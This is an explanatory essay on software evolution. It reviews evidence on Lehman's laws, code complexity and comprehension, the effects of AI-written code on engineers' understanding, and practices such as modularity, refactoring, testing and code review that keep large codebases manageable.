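| 6. Continuing growth | 9 | 0 | Valid |
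| 7. Declining quality | 1 | 3 | Inconsistent results |
| 8. Feedback system | 1 | 1 | Inconsistent results |

Programs in use keep changing and growing, and later work agrees. In the study of nine programs, these were the only two laws that held for all of them. (Herraiz and colleagues list that study as covering 40 programs, which is a misprint.)

The eight-to-one count against the complexity law is much less convincing than it looks. Five of the eight studies measured only size. They counted against the law because growth didn't slow down, but a program can keep growing as it becomes more complex if, for example, its team gets bigger. Lehman and his colleagues had inferred rising complexity from slowing growth, which is no more reliable. The studies also overlap, since at least three of them examined Linux.

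That leaves three studies that measured complexity, and two of them were more cautious than the table. Israeli and Feitelson thought the clean-up they saw in Linux seemed to support the law. Neamtiu and colleagues wrote that the laws they couldn't confirm were "not necessarily contradicted" and needed more precise definitions. In the only study on Lehman's side, Bauer and Pizka reviewed eight projects qualitatively and took no measurements. Herraiz and colleagues themselves said it was unclear whether any of the laws other than 1 and 6 were invalid.

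Researchers can reach different verdicts even from the same evidence. The study of nine programs extended the same group's earlier study of seven, which had confirmed the complexity law, according to Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou. Herraiz and colleagues count a 1982 study by Lawrence as support for the complexity law, but Neamtiu and colleagues report that it found little evidence for any law except the first.

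The law of declining quality has a similar problem. Israeli and Feitelson used a "maintainability index", which combines the size and complexity of functions with the share of comments, and found that it improved over the years. But they calculated it from averages, so adding many small functions raises the index even if nobody improves the existing code. They also noted that Linux was gaining users, which is separate evidence against declining quality, though people may adopt a system because it is free or supports their hardware.

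### Did the critics use the wrong measures?

Lehman did not accept that Linux had refuted him. In 2001 he called it an anomaly and questioned whether the results were comparable with his own, because he had plotted the number of modules against release numbers, while Godfrey and Tu had plotted lines of code against dates. Lehman and his colleagues had already argued that the number of lines was "very much a matter of individual programmer taste and habit". One programmer may need thirty lines for a job that another does in ten, while a module at least corresponds to some part of what the program does.

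Herraiz and colleagues reply that neither the laws nor Lehman's other publications specify which measures to use. Lehman chose modules and release numbers largely because companies gave him one set of figures per release and no access to their code. Several later studies, some covering thousands of programs, found that counting lines gives results comparable to counting files. In Linux, the number of source files grew at roughly the same rate as the number of lines. The critics therefore have the stronger case on size.

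The choice between dates and release numbers is harder to settle. Suppose a program grows by 1,000 lines in every release, and its developers go from one release a year to one a month. Growth per release is constant, but growth per year has risen twelvefold. OS/360 showed the opposite effect because its releases became less frequent. Godfrey and Tu had a good reason to use dates. Linux had stable and experimental versions side by side, and putting them in a single sequence would have created false dips. Herraiz and colleagues found only two studies that recommended dates over release numbers, but add that some of the simulations supporting Lehman's laws also used calendar time.

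Measuring growth by date is better than measuring it by release for judging whether people can keep up, because how much people learn depends on time rather than the number of releases. But the pattern over time also depends on outside events. Linux sometimes jumped in size because its developers added a large component that others had built, such as its sound system. Israeli and Feitelson found that growth became roughly linear in version 2.6, after the project changed how it released new versions. Extending a curve fitted to Linux's first six years would have greatly overestimated its later growth.

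Lehman's objection applies only to the tests based on growth, not to the finding that the typical Linux function became simpler while the number of very complex functions rose.

### Complexity between the parts

Cyclomatic complexity measures the branching inside a function, not how functions depend on each other. If a programmer splits one function that scores 30 into ten that score about 4 each, the average score per function will fall. But a reader who wants to understand the whole job now has to follow the connections between ten functions. This may be much easier than reading the original function if each piece has a clear purpose, but it may be harder if not.

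Neamtiu and colleagues measured some of these connections. The average number of calls that a function makes to other functions rose in two of the nine programs and fell in five. They also measured *common coupling*, which occurs when modules share a variable, so that a change in one module can affect the others. Total coupling rose in all nine programs, but coupling per possible pair of modules fell in eight.

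Dividing by the number of possible pairs of modules makes the result look better than it is. Samba grew from 2 modules to 479, which increased the possible pairs from 1 to 114,481, so the ratio would have fallen even if coupling had risen ten-thousandfold. The ratio shows that most modules do not share variables with most others, which is good, but a programmer who changes a shared variable has to deal with the actual connections. Israeli and Feitelson left common coupling out of their study of Linux because it is extremely difficult to trace properly, so their figures can't show whether complexity moved from the functions into the links between them.

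Complexity can also move outside a program. Developers often build on packages, which are ready-made software that other people publish, and those packages usually rely on further packages. Decan, Mens and Grosjean (2019) compared seven collections of packages, including npm for JavaScript and Packagist for PHP, in *An empirical comparison of dependency network evolution in seven software packaging ecosystems*. The networks of packages tended to grow over time, and most packages depended on others. Many had a large and increasing number of indirect dependencies, meaning packages needed by the packages they use. Most packages relied on the same small proportion of packages.

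Developers can often use a package without understanding how it works, so a longer chain of dependencies doesn't necessarily mean they understand less. But if something deep in the chain fails or changes unexpectedly, they may have to work out the behaviour of code that they didn't choose directly and have never read. Measurements of their own program don't include this code.

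## Do programmers understand less of the code they maintain?

Lehman's laws are about people, because complexity matters only if it makes a program harder to understand and change. The tests on Linux, glibc and other programs measured code, so they are evidence about understanding only if people find code with higher complexity scores harder to follow.

*Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) compared 121 measures with how well people understood real code. The researchers took 50 functions from ten Java programs and gave 63 people up to eight each to read. Thirty-eight of the people were bachelor's students and 13 were professional developers. They could look up anything on the web. Once they clicked a button to say they understood a function, it disappeared and they answered three questions about it, such as what a name in the code meant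 or why the function used a particular outside component.

Most of the measures described the code, such as its length and cyclomatic complexity, but 11 described its documentation and five the reader's experience. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, 73 measures remained, and 51 of those had no meaningful correlation with any indicator of understanding. The strongest correlation with the number of correct answers was only −0.16, on a scale where −1 and 1 are perfect. It was also the opposite of what one would expect, since people did slightly worse on functions whose text was more coherent. Statistical models that combined many measures reached a correlation of 0.37, but their predictions were still off by about one question in three.

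Given this result, a falling average score is weak evidence that programmers understood Linux better. But the result doesn't show that complexity is harmless. The researchers left out trivial and very complicated functions, so the ones they tested were all roughly 30 to 70 lines long, and we can learn little from the test about the 400 worst functions in Linux.

*Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study*, a 2026 paper, found that the number of lines in a function correlates strongly with past measures of comprehension and may have distorted the results of earlier studies. It also found that comments tend to appear in large, complex and hard-to-read code, so a researcher who simply compared commented code with uncommented code could conclude that comments make code harder to understand.

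The readers were also poor judges of their own understanding. They said they understood the function in about 69% of cases, but in nearly three in ten of those cases they got at most one of the three questions right. Scalabrino and colleagues later interviewed five experienced developers about the most deceptive function. Three said they understood it, but one of them realised while describing it that he didn't know why it contained a loop. Surveys that ask programmers whether they understand their code will probably overstate their understanding.

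Studies of whole programs have reached opposite conclusions. According to Scalabrino and colleagues, Capiluppi and colleagues calculated that understandability usually rose over the lives of 19 open-source programs, while Bansiya and Davis found that it fell as programs gained features. Each team calculated understandability from the code with its own formula. Capiluppi's formula used file sizes and how developers had sorted the files into directories, and nobody had checked it against human readers. Bansiya and Davis's formula gives larger designs lower scores, so a growing program will tend to score worse whether or not anyone finds it harder to follow.

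### How much time goes into understanding code

If programs became harder to follow as they grew, programmers would probably spend more of their time trying to understand them. Researchers monitored 78 professional developers at two IT companies in China for a total of 3,148 working hours. The developers spent about 58% of their time on comprehension, 24% on moving around the code and other material, and only 5% on editing. Earlier estimates of the time spent on comprehension were around half, but some were little more than anecdotes, so the difference isn't evidence that the share has grown.

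The 58% includes more than time spent reading code. Software on the developers' computers recorded keystrokes and mouse movements and counted most pauses of up to five minutes as comprehension. Developers spent about 20% of their working time on comprehension in their programming tools, 27% in web browsers and 10% in documents. Much of the browsing was searching for solutions to technical problems.

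The seven projects ranged from 300,000 to 10 million lines of code and from 14 to 68 months in age. The share of time spent on comprehension had almost no correlation with a project's age (0.09). However, seven projects are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and all were less than six years old. The share was 56% to 64% in the three projects in maintenance and 52% to 59% in the four still in development. The developers attributed the higher share in maintenance partly to the larger amount of code and partly to staff turnover, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

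The share rose much more clearly with the number of outside libraries a project used, which ranged from 2 to 25 (correlation 0.88). This fits the worry that complexity moves from a program into the packages it depends on. However, all four Java projects used more libraries than any of the three in C#, a similar language, and developers thought the C# programming tools made code easier to explore.

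Developers with less than three years of experience spent 66% of their time on comprehension, compared with 44% for those with more than five years. If a company replaced experienced developers with beginners, the share of time spent on comprehension could therefore rise even if the code stayed the same.

Time spent on comprehension is an ambiguous measure of understanding, though. A developer may read for longer because the code is difficult or because they are being careful. If developers stopped reading their code, they would spend no time on comprehension and would eventually understand none of it.

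### Fifteen years of a telephone system

*Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 2001) used a much longer record, from the software for a telephone switching system with about 100 million lines of source code. More than 10,000 developers had worked on the software over fifteen years, and nearly all of those the researchers dealt with agreed that it was getting harder to maintain.

The researchers called code *decayed* if it is "more difficult to change than it should be", in terms of the work required, the time taken or the quality of the result. The phrase "than it should be" excludes code that is hard to change only because its job is inherently difficult. But nobody knows exactly how difficult a change should be, which makes decay hard to measure, so the researchers looked for symptoms of it in about 27,000 recorded changes to one subsystem with some 2,500 files.

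One symptom was a rise in the chance that a change touched more than one file, from under 2% in 1989 to over 5% in 1996. This symptom probably bears most directly on understanding, because a developer who has to change several files often needs colleagues to explain the unfamiliar ones. Eick and colleagues acknowledged that the subsystem's growth could explain some of the increase. Reorganisation may also have contributed. One of the organisations working on the system made developers responsible for features instead of particular modules, so they had to change whichever modules a feature required.

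The division between modules also weakened. In 1988, there were two clear groups of modules, and developers usually changed modules in one group without touching the other. The distance between the groups, relative to their spread, fell from 6.4 in 1988 to 3.8 in 1989, and then only to 3.6 by 1996. New functions may have broken the original design. For example, the designers of switching systems had assumed that telephones stay in one place, which isn't true of mobile phones. But most of the weakening happened in 1989, around the time when changes were least likely to touch several files, so the two symptoms don't seem to come from the same process.

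A third line of evidence was faults. Graves, Karr and colleagues, in *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*, defined decayed code as code whose structure makes it unnecessarily hard to understand or change, but measured decay by counting faults. Their best model scored each module by adding up this quantity for all its past changes:

e^(−0.75 × years since the change) × log(lines added + lines deleted)

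Large, recent changes count most in predicting faults. A change's weight falls to 47% after one year and to about 11% after three. Adding a module's size or complexity to its change history didn't improve the predictions. In a simpler model, code that was a year older than otherwise similar code had about two-thirds as many faults.

The old code was the most reliable part of the system, contrary to what the word "decay" suggests. This could be because developers were not yet familiar with recent changes, as Lehman's law of familiarity would predict. But it could also be because users had already found most of the faults in the older code, which would happen even if nobody understood the code.

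The evidence on effort is thinner. Eick and colleagues had records of working hours for only 54 features, such as call waiting. Features that touched more files took more work, as expected, and their model explained 38% of the variation. But nearly half of that depended on the puzzling result that features with more individual edits took less work. This result seems to have come from about five unusual features. The model also compares features with each other, so it can't show whether the same feature would have taken more work in 1996 than in 1989.

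Eick and colleagues concluded that the system had decayed, but that evidence of "dramatic, widespread decay is lacking". Developers could still add features to it after fifteen years. However, a program that nobody can change any more is unlikely to produce fifteen years of records, so the sample favours programs that people kept under control. Eick and colleagues mention anecdotal reports of systems that could no longer be changed.

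### When the people who know the code leave

People can also come to understand less of a program that hasn't changed. In the experiment with the 50 Java functions, understanding varied slightly more between people reading the same function than between functions read by the same person. So understanding depends partly on who maintains the program, and in most companies those people change over time.

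Studies of IT companies have reported turnover of between 20% and 35%. If a quarter of a team leaves every year at random, about 24% of the original members remain after five years. At the two companies in China, one developer said half of his team sometimes left while a program was in maintenance, and the newcomers needed more time to understand the code. This fits Naur's view that people hold the theory of a program in their heads.

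It is less clear how much damage this does. Mockus found that software quality suffered when developers left and that newcomers had no effect. Foucault and colleagues found the reverse. In the telephone system, modules changed by many people were no more likely to have faults than modules changed by few. Eick and colleagues suggested that strong programming standards might have prevented the expected confusion. All of these results concern quality, but a program can work well for years after the last person who understood it has left, and the loss shows up when somebody needs to change it.

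Developers leave some of their knowledge in comments. Sridharan, Mäntylä and Rantala (2025), in *Detection, Classification and Prevalence of Self-Admitted Aging Debt*, searched more than 9,000 open-source projects for comments admitting that code was out of date, and found them in over 21%. One developer wrote about outdated code, "we'll probably keep them forever anyway for backwards compatibility".

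A comment like that helps the next developer understand why the code is still there. Old code that nobody has labelled is more dangerous, and the search couldn't count it. Sridharan and colleagues mention Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $460 million in less than an hour because of outdated code.

### Code that AI models write

When a programmer leaves, the company loses some understanding of its code. If an AI model wrote the code, perhaps nobody ever understood it, since an engineer might have described what they wanted, run some tests and approved the result without learning how the code works.

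AI now writes most of the code at some of the companies that build it. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent ten minutes a day reading over the code they had contributed. Reading 45 times as much with the same care would take seven and a half hours.

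The number of lines overstates how much there is to understand, because AI models may write longer code than a person would for the same job. Engineers also don't need to read all of it equally closely. A script used once and deleted needs less attention than code that controls access to a company's models. But these differences would have to offset most of a 45-fold increase for engineers to understand the same share of their code as in 2024.

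Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. People understood what they were changing, at least at the time, in at most that share of cases, because someone can steer a change without reading any code, by rejecting a result that looks wrong and asking for another.

### Do people learn less when AI helps?

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people understand code less well if AI helps them write it. They recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group could use an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, while the other group worked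 without it. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and it was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but a difference that small could easily have been due to chance. Some engineers spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time the assistant saved them.

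The averages hide large differences in how people used the AI. The researchers identified six patterns of use from screen recordings, and Anthropic's published account of the trial gives the results for each.

| How engineers used the AI | Engineers | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
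| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The twelve engineers in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. The twelve in the top three averaged about 33%. This difference doesn't show that AI does no harm as long as people ask it for explanations, because the engineers chose for themselves how to use it, and those who wanted to understand the code might have scored well anyway. The groups are also tiny, and the highest score comes from just two people.

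The engineers in this trial were learning something new, and they took the quiz straight afterwards. Someone who already knows a library well may lose much less by having AI use it for them. But the assistant in this trial answered requests in a sidebar. An engineer who supervises several AI agents sees less of the code as they write it, so the effect on understanding could be larger than in the trial.

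A later experiment suggests that the gap can last beyond the first quiz. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students programmed with AI and 26 without. Immediately afterwards, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those with AI. On a second quiz, 41% of the students with AI couldn't recall any line, up from 24%, while the figure for those without AI stayed at 4%. The students without AI also scored higher overall on both quizzes.

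Remembering a line is different from understanding it, and experienced programmers often forget exact wording. The students without AI also worked longer. On one task they averaged 11.4 minutes, compared with 5.9 for the AI group, so the AI group may have learned less partly because they spent less time with the code. This difference in time wouldn't matter much to an employer who wants to know how well people understand their work, because saving time is the main reason for using AI.

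### Why the results differ

At least one experiment has found a gain. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review that also covers learning outside programming, describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an AI assistant raised participants' scores by 0.27 standard deviations on a later test taken without AI, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who used the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

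Another set of trials in the review, with 1,222 participants, found the opposite on average. AI improved people's immediate performance but reduced their later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. Despite the different averages, people who use AI to get explanations tend to keep or gain understanding, and those who use it to avoid the work tend to lose it, much as in Shen and Tamkin's trial. People chose how to use the AI in all three cases, so none of them proves that telling people who delegate to AI to ask more questions would help.

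Data from outside experiments are consistent with this but harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined the practice records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025 for signs that they were letting AI do the work. Among most users, those with stronger signs improved more slowly, but this was not the case among users linked to teams for the ICPC and the IOI, two major programming competitions. These users may have used AI to practise more effectively. Competitions that prohibit AI may also have selected people who were still learning, since anyone who relied on AI too heavily would have struggled to qualify.

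Most companies run nothing like such a competition. Their engineers keep access to AI while they work, so a manager who sees only the finished code can't tell which engineers understand it. Delegating to AI also looks better under a deadline. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the engineers who had AI write everything finished fastest.

### Is AI-written code harder to maintain?

AI could also affect understanding by making the code itself easier or harder for the next person to follow. *A Survey on Large Language Model Impact on Software Evolvability and Maintainability* (Matias, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 papers published between 2020 and 2024. It found benefits for understanding, testing, debugging and repairing code. For example, AI can summarise unfamiliar code and write documentation that people would otherwise have skipped. It also found that models produced incorrect code,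 lacked enough knowledge of the field a program was for, and gave inconsistent results when a request was reworded. Some researchers warned that AI could obscure the intentions behind a program's design.

The survey is a poor guide to current AI because it covers models such as GPT-4 and stops before AI models wrote most of the code at leading companies. Today's models make fewer of the errors it describes. A more lasting limitation is that most of the papers examined single tasks, such as fixing one fault or summarising one function. Matias and colleagues concluded that AI can make software easier to maintain and adapt, but that its risks may undermine this in the long run. Studies of single tasks are weak evidence about the long run, because the problems Lehman described build up through hundreds of changes over years.

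More reliable AI doesn't ensure that engineers understand their code either. They have to keep reading AI-written code if every second change contains an error, but if only one in a thousand does, reading it mostly looks like a waste of time and they will probably stop. When a serious error did appear, they would have less practice at finding errors and know less about the surrounding code.

### Output without familiarity

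AI weakens the limit on a program's growth described by Lehman's law of familiarity, because a model can read the relevant code each time it makes a change. If the model is good enough, the program can keep growing even when its engineers no longer know what is in it, so they don't have to catch up.

Nobody has directly measured whether engineers understand a smaller share of their companies' code than they used to. Anthropic's 45-fold increase measures output, and the quiz scores measure what people learned in short tasks. It is reasonable to infer from these that the share has fallen, since even the most favourable trial found only a modest gain in learning, and no study has shown understanding increasing nearly as much as the amount of code. A company could test this by picking recent changes at random, asking the engineers who approved them to explain what the code does and predict how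 it would behave in unusual cases, and repeating the exercise every few months. The engineers' own impressions would not be enough, because the readers of those 50 Java functions often thought they understood code that they didn't.

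## What kept large codebases understandable?

Programmers have been adding functions to Unix, Windows and Linux for decades, although no one could keep all the code of any of these systems in mind. They managed this partly by reducing how much each programmer needed to know before making a change.

One small example is sys32_ioctl, a function in Linux's code for SPARC processors. Like many of the kernel's most complex functions, it handled requests identified by number. It first appeared in 1997 and relied on a long *switch statement*, which lists the possible numbers and the code to run for each. As the list grew, so did the function's cyclomatic complexity, which reached almost 600 by early 2001, the highest that Israeli and Feitelson found in any version of Linux.

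That was in the stable version. In the experimental version, programmers had redesigned the function a year earlier. In outline, the old design was:

```
if the request is number 1: (all the code for request 1)
if the request is number 2: (all the code for request 2)
... and so on for every request
```

The new one put the code for each request into its own small function, called a handler, and listed the handlers in a table:

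```
find the request in the table
run the handler listed next to it
```

The function's cyclomatic complexity fell to 6. Critics of the measure call this kind of improvement an illusion, because it counts the cases in a switch statement but not the rows of a table. The kernel still handles the same requests, and a tester still has as many to try. Israeli and Feitelson replied that a table is easier to understand and maintain, so they considered the reduction real.

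They didn't test this on readers, but they are probably right about a programmer who wants to change how the program handles one request. The programmer can find the right row and read one handler, without checking whether the change disturbs hundreds of lines of neighbouring code. An inspector who has to check every request gains much less.

### Dividing a program into modules

Modularity does something similar for a whole program. In the airline's booking system, the programmers responsible for payments might offer everyone else a single function that charges a card and returns whether the payment succeeded. Somebody working on seats can then use this *interface* without understanding the code behind it.

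A program's *propagation cost* is one measure of how well it is divided. It is the average share of files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through other files. Suppose a program has 100 files in ten separate groups of ten, and the files in each group all depend on each other. A change to one file can affect at most ten files, so the propagation cost is 10%. If programmers add ten dependencies that link the groups in a ring, a change to any file could affect all 100, and the propagation cost rises to 100%.

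*Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2006) mapped the dependencies in Linux and in Mozilla, a web browser that began as a commercial product. Linux was more modular than the first version of Mozilla. Mozilla's developers then redesigned the browser to make it more modular, and the new version was more modular than Linux. So programmers can greatly improve the structure of an existing large program. However, the comparison covers only one redesign, and it measured dependencies rather than how well anyone understood the code.

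The history of Firefox, the browser that grew out of Mozilla, suggests that such gains don't last by themselves. *How maintainable is the Firefox codebase?* (Almossawi, 2013) measured 23 major releases. Propagation cost rose from 4% in version 1.0 to 24% in version 5.0. In an average release, a change to one file could affect about 10 others directly and about 2,300 indirectly.

Over the whole series, the code inside the files became simpler on average, and files had fewer direct dependencies relative to the number possible. Someone who looked only at those two measures would have concluded that Firefox was getting easier to understand. But a few badly placed dependencies can connect parts that used to be separate, as in the ring example.

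Propagation cost exaggerates the problem because it measures how far changes could spread, and most don't spread that far. If a programmer speeds up the payment code without changing its interface, nobody else has to change their code.

Firefox's propagation cost stopped rising after version 5.0, when its developers switched from roughly yearly releases to one every six weeks. Almossawi concluded that the switch had helped. Small releases leave developers with less to relearn each time, and Israeli and Feitelson thought the Linux developers might have adopted regular releases in version 2.6 partly for this reason. But a six-week release naturally changes less than a yearly one. Firefox gained about 78,000 lines per release after the switch, compared with 116,000 before, so it was growing more than five times as fast per year. Propagation cost levelled off despite the faster growth, which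 is encouraging, but other changes in the same period could be the reason.

A better test of modularity is how it affects the people who work on the code. *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity* studied this at one successful software company, using eight versions of its product. Developers who worked in the more tangled parts were less productive and more likely to leave, and those parts had more defects. The tangle may not be the whole cause, because managers may have assigned the most tangled code to newcomers, who would have been slower anywhere. But tangled code is already hard to understand, and if it also drives developers away, the company loses the few who understood it.

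### Refactoring Windows

Refactoring is the usual way to improve the structure of a program without starting again. Microsoft had a team refactor Windows over several years, and *A Field Study of Refactoring Challenges and Benefits* (Kim, Zimmermann and Nagappan, 2012) includes interviews with six of its key members. Windows consists of thousands of *binaries*, or separately built program files. These depended on each other so much that two teams working on unrelated features could break each other's work.

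The team gave each binary a layer number and prohibited lower layers from depending on higher ones. Someone reading a binary in a low layer could then ignore everything above it. The team also split up binaries that did several jobs and set up an automatic check that rejected any change that broke the layering. Without this check, other programmers could have gradually undone the work by taking shortcuts.

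The refactoring team made only 1.3% of the changes to Windows 7, but these reached about 95% of its binaries. Kim and colleagues found that dependencies increased overall from Windows Vista to Windows 7, but less where the team had done the most work. Binaries in the most refactored quarter gained 0.39 dependencies for every one that the average modified binary gained, compared with 0.72 for those in the quarter with the most changes of any kind. So the team mostly slowed the growth in dependencies. The total stayed level or fell only among the most refactored 12% of binaries.

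Post-release defects fell by about 12% more in the most refactored quarter of binaries than in modified binaries generally. This doesn't prove that refactoring was responsible, because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the developers' expertise or the kinds of features they added could also explain the difference. Their follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Refactoring Challenges and Benefits at Microsoft*, found that the 5% of modules the team worked on most lost more dependencies and improved more on several complexity measures than the rest, but also grew more.

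A much smaller project provides better evidence about effort. In *Metrics Driven Reengineering and Continuous Code Improvement at Meta*, Mockus, Rigby and colleagues describe earlier work by Geppert and colleagues on 30,000 lines of code within a system of 7 million. Forty developers had modified those lines over five years. Restructuring halved the amount of code needed for the same functions, almost eliminated user-reported defects, and reduced the effort per change by 11%. That saving is useful but modest for code that had shrunk by half, and a team that rarely changes a piece of code might never save as much effort as the restructuring took.

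### When refactoring goes wrong

Refactoring can also introduce faults, because somebody who reorganises code without fully understanding it may remove a part that matters. In a survey of 328 Microsoft engineers by Kim and colleagues, 77% mentioned this risk, while 43% said that they had seen refactoring make code more readable. On average, they spent about 13 hours a month on refactoring, or 8% of a 160-hour month. The typical Microsoft engineer probably spent less, since the survey went only to people who had mentioned refactoring in their notes on recent changes.

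Studies of refactoring and faults have had conflicting results. Ratzinger and colleagues found that defects fell after periods with more refactoring, but Weißgerber and Diehl found that bug reports often increased. *An Empirical Investigation into the Role of API-Level Refactorings during Software Evolution* (Kim, Cai and Kim, 2011) examined 26,523 revisions of three open-source projects and found more bug fixes after programmers had refactored the interfaces between parts.

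An increase in bug fixes after refactoring is hard to interpret. The refactoring may have caused the bugs or made old ones easier to find. Programmers also tend to refactor code they are about to change for other reasons, and those changes introduce bugs of their own.

In *Which Refactoring Reduces Bug Rate?*, Amit and Feitelson used a much larger sample of 61,331 refactoring changes from 1,531 projects and compared them with random changes. In the following three months, the rate of bug fixes fell substantially in 17% of the refactored files, compared with 12% of files after random changes. Without that comparison, refactoring would have appeared more than three times as effective. The average benefit seems to be real but small, at least over three months. Refactoring may improve understanding more than it reduces bugs, but few studies have measured its effect on understanding directly.

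### Releases that became simpler

In *Studying Software Evolution for Taming Software Complexity*, Suh and Neamtiu searched the histories of seven open-source programs for releases in which complexity had fallen, then read the code to find out what the programmers had done. Total cyclomatic complexity fell in only about 9% of releases. In BIND, a program that translates internet names into addresses, it fell in 11 of 67 development releases but in 3 of 104 maintenance releases, in which programmers mostly made small repairs.

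The most common simplification was to replace repeated code with a single function. SQLite, for example, had three copies of the instructions for returning a single number from the database. In version 3.0.3, its developers put these instructions into one function, so anyone who wanted to understand or correct them had to read only one copy. Developers also moved related functions into their own modules and hid awkward details of the operating system behind simpler functions.

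These steps had side effects. Moving functions into a new module makes the old module smaller, but some connections within one module now run between two. Suh and Neamtiu concluded that lowering one measure of complexity necessarily raises another. That seems too strong, since some programs contain code that nobody needs, but the trade-off is a good reason not to judge a clean-up by a single measure.

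Rewriting a whole part of a program had the largest effects. In one release of BIND, a rewrite cut the code that reads configuration files from 18,516 lines to 6,287, and another component shrank from 6,467 lines to 1,455. Connections between modules fell from 1,338 to 1,214. But connections per possible pair of modules rose slightly because the program had fewer modules, so a manager who used that ratio as a target would have counted the clean-up as a failure.

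Such rewrites were rare. Most other reductions seemed accidental, and some came from trivial changes, such as deleting debugging code.

### What Unix programmers agreed on

Unix has grown from 13,000 lines of code to more than 10 million over almost five decades. In *Two Studies of Software Evolution*, Wilson (2021) reviews research on this history by Diomidis Spinellis and colleagues. As the code grew, programmers divided it into more modules and formatted it more consistently. The complexity of its parts rose and fell repeatedly, and Spinellis and Paris Avgeriou describe what looks like a "self-correcting process". This fits Lehman's view that complexity rises unless people work against it, and suggests that Unix programmers did that work for decades.

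The designers of large codebases made many of their most important decisions at the beginning and kept most of them. For instance, Unix treats many devices as files, so a programmer who knows how to read a file already knows roughly how to read from a keyboard. Conventions like this help people understand unfamiliar code because it resembles code they already know. A convention is easy to agree on at the start but hard to change later, because so much code depends on it by then.

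Unix relied more on conventions than on strict enforcement. This worked less well as the system came to include large components from other organisations, which follow their own designs. Somebody who knows the core's conventions may have to learn new ones for each of these components. Unix also accumulated duplicate functions and others that hardly anybody uses.

Spinellis, Panos Louridas and Maria Kechagia examined 66 snapshots of Unix from four decades and found that improvements in programming practice appeared "to be slowing or even reversing". The slowing may be harmless, because once programmers have agreed on how to format code, for example, they can't gain much more from formatting. But a reversal would mean that they were losing some of their earlier gains. Spinellis and colleagues thought that programmers would need new sources of innovation, so we shouldn't assume that the methods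 that got Unix to 10 million lines would work equally well at 100 million.

### Types, tests, reviews and documentation

Programmers also rely on several everyday practices to manage large programs. The evidence for these is more mixed than their popularity suggests.

A *type system* keeps track of what kind of value each name stands for, such as a date or a seat number, and rejects code that confuses them. When programmers write the types down, readers can see what a function accepts without searching the program. *An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability* (Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues, 2014) compared how programmers did the same kinds of tasks with and without written types. The types helped them use undocumented code and fix type errors, but not find errors in the program's logic. A large comparison of real projects on the website GitHub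 linked some typed languages with slightly fewer defects, but most of its results did not hold up when other researchers reanalysed the data.

*Automated tests* run a program on chosen inputs and check the results, so a programmer can find out whether a change broke something without knowing every part that depends on the changed code. *Realizing quality improvement through test driven development* (Nagappan, Maximilien and colleagues, 2008) studied three teams at Microsoft and one at IBM that wrote tests before the code itself. Their code had far fewer defects than that of similar teams that didn't, but their managers estimated that development took longer. The teams weren't assigned at random, and later experiments have often found no clear advantage in writing tests first instead of afterwards. Both groups in those experiments wrote tests, so the results aren't evidence against testing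 itself.

In *code review*, a second programmer reads a change before it becomes part of the program. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) found that Microsoft developers mainly expected reviews to catch defects, but that reviewers' comments were more often about improving the code in other ways, such as readability. Reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change. Review therefore takes a second person's time, but afterwards two people know something about the code, which is useful when one of them leaves.

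Documentation can explain why code exists, which is often impossible to tell from the code. *A Realistic Empirical Evaluation of the Costs and Benefits of UML in Software Maintenance* (Dzidek, Arisholm and Briand, 2008) describes an experiment in which some professional developers were given diagrams of the program they had to change. Those with diagrams made more correct changes, but they didn't save time overall because they also had to update the diagrams. The diagrams in the experiment were accurate, but in many companies they are years out of date.

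### Working safely without understanding everything

Some of these remedies make code easier to understand. Others let people change a program safely without understanding most of it, and several do both.

| Remedy | How it helps people understand the code | How it helps people work without understanding all of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modules and interfaces | Related code is in one place | People can use a module without reading it |
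| Refactoring | There is less repeated or tangled code to read | A change is less likely to affect distant parts |
| Shared conventions | New code resembles familiar code | People can guess how to use an unfamiliar part |
| Types | They tell readers what a function accepts | The computer rejects some mistakes |
| Automated tests | They give examples of what the code should do | A failed test warns that a change broke something |
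| Code review | A second person learns about the change | A second person may notice a mistake |
| Documentation | It explains the purpose of the code | It tells people how to use a part they haven't read |

The right-hand column shows how a program can keep growing while people understand a smaller share of it. If each of a thousand programmers knows one module well and relies on interfaces for the rest, the program can be far larger than one person could learn. Interfaces and tests therefore loosen the limit that Lehman's law of familiarity puts on growth. This arrangement suits a company that wants its booking system to work.

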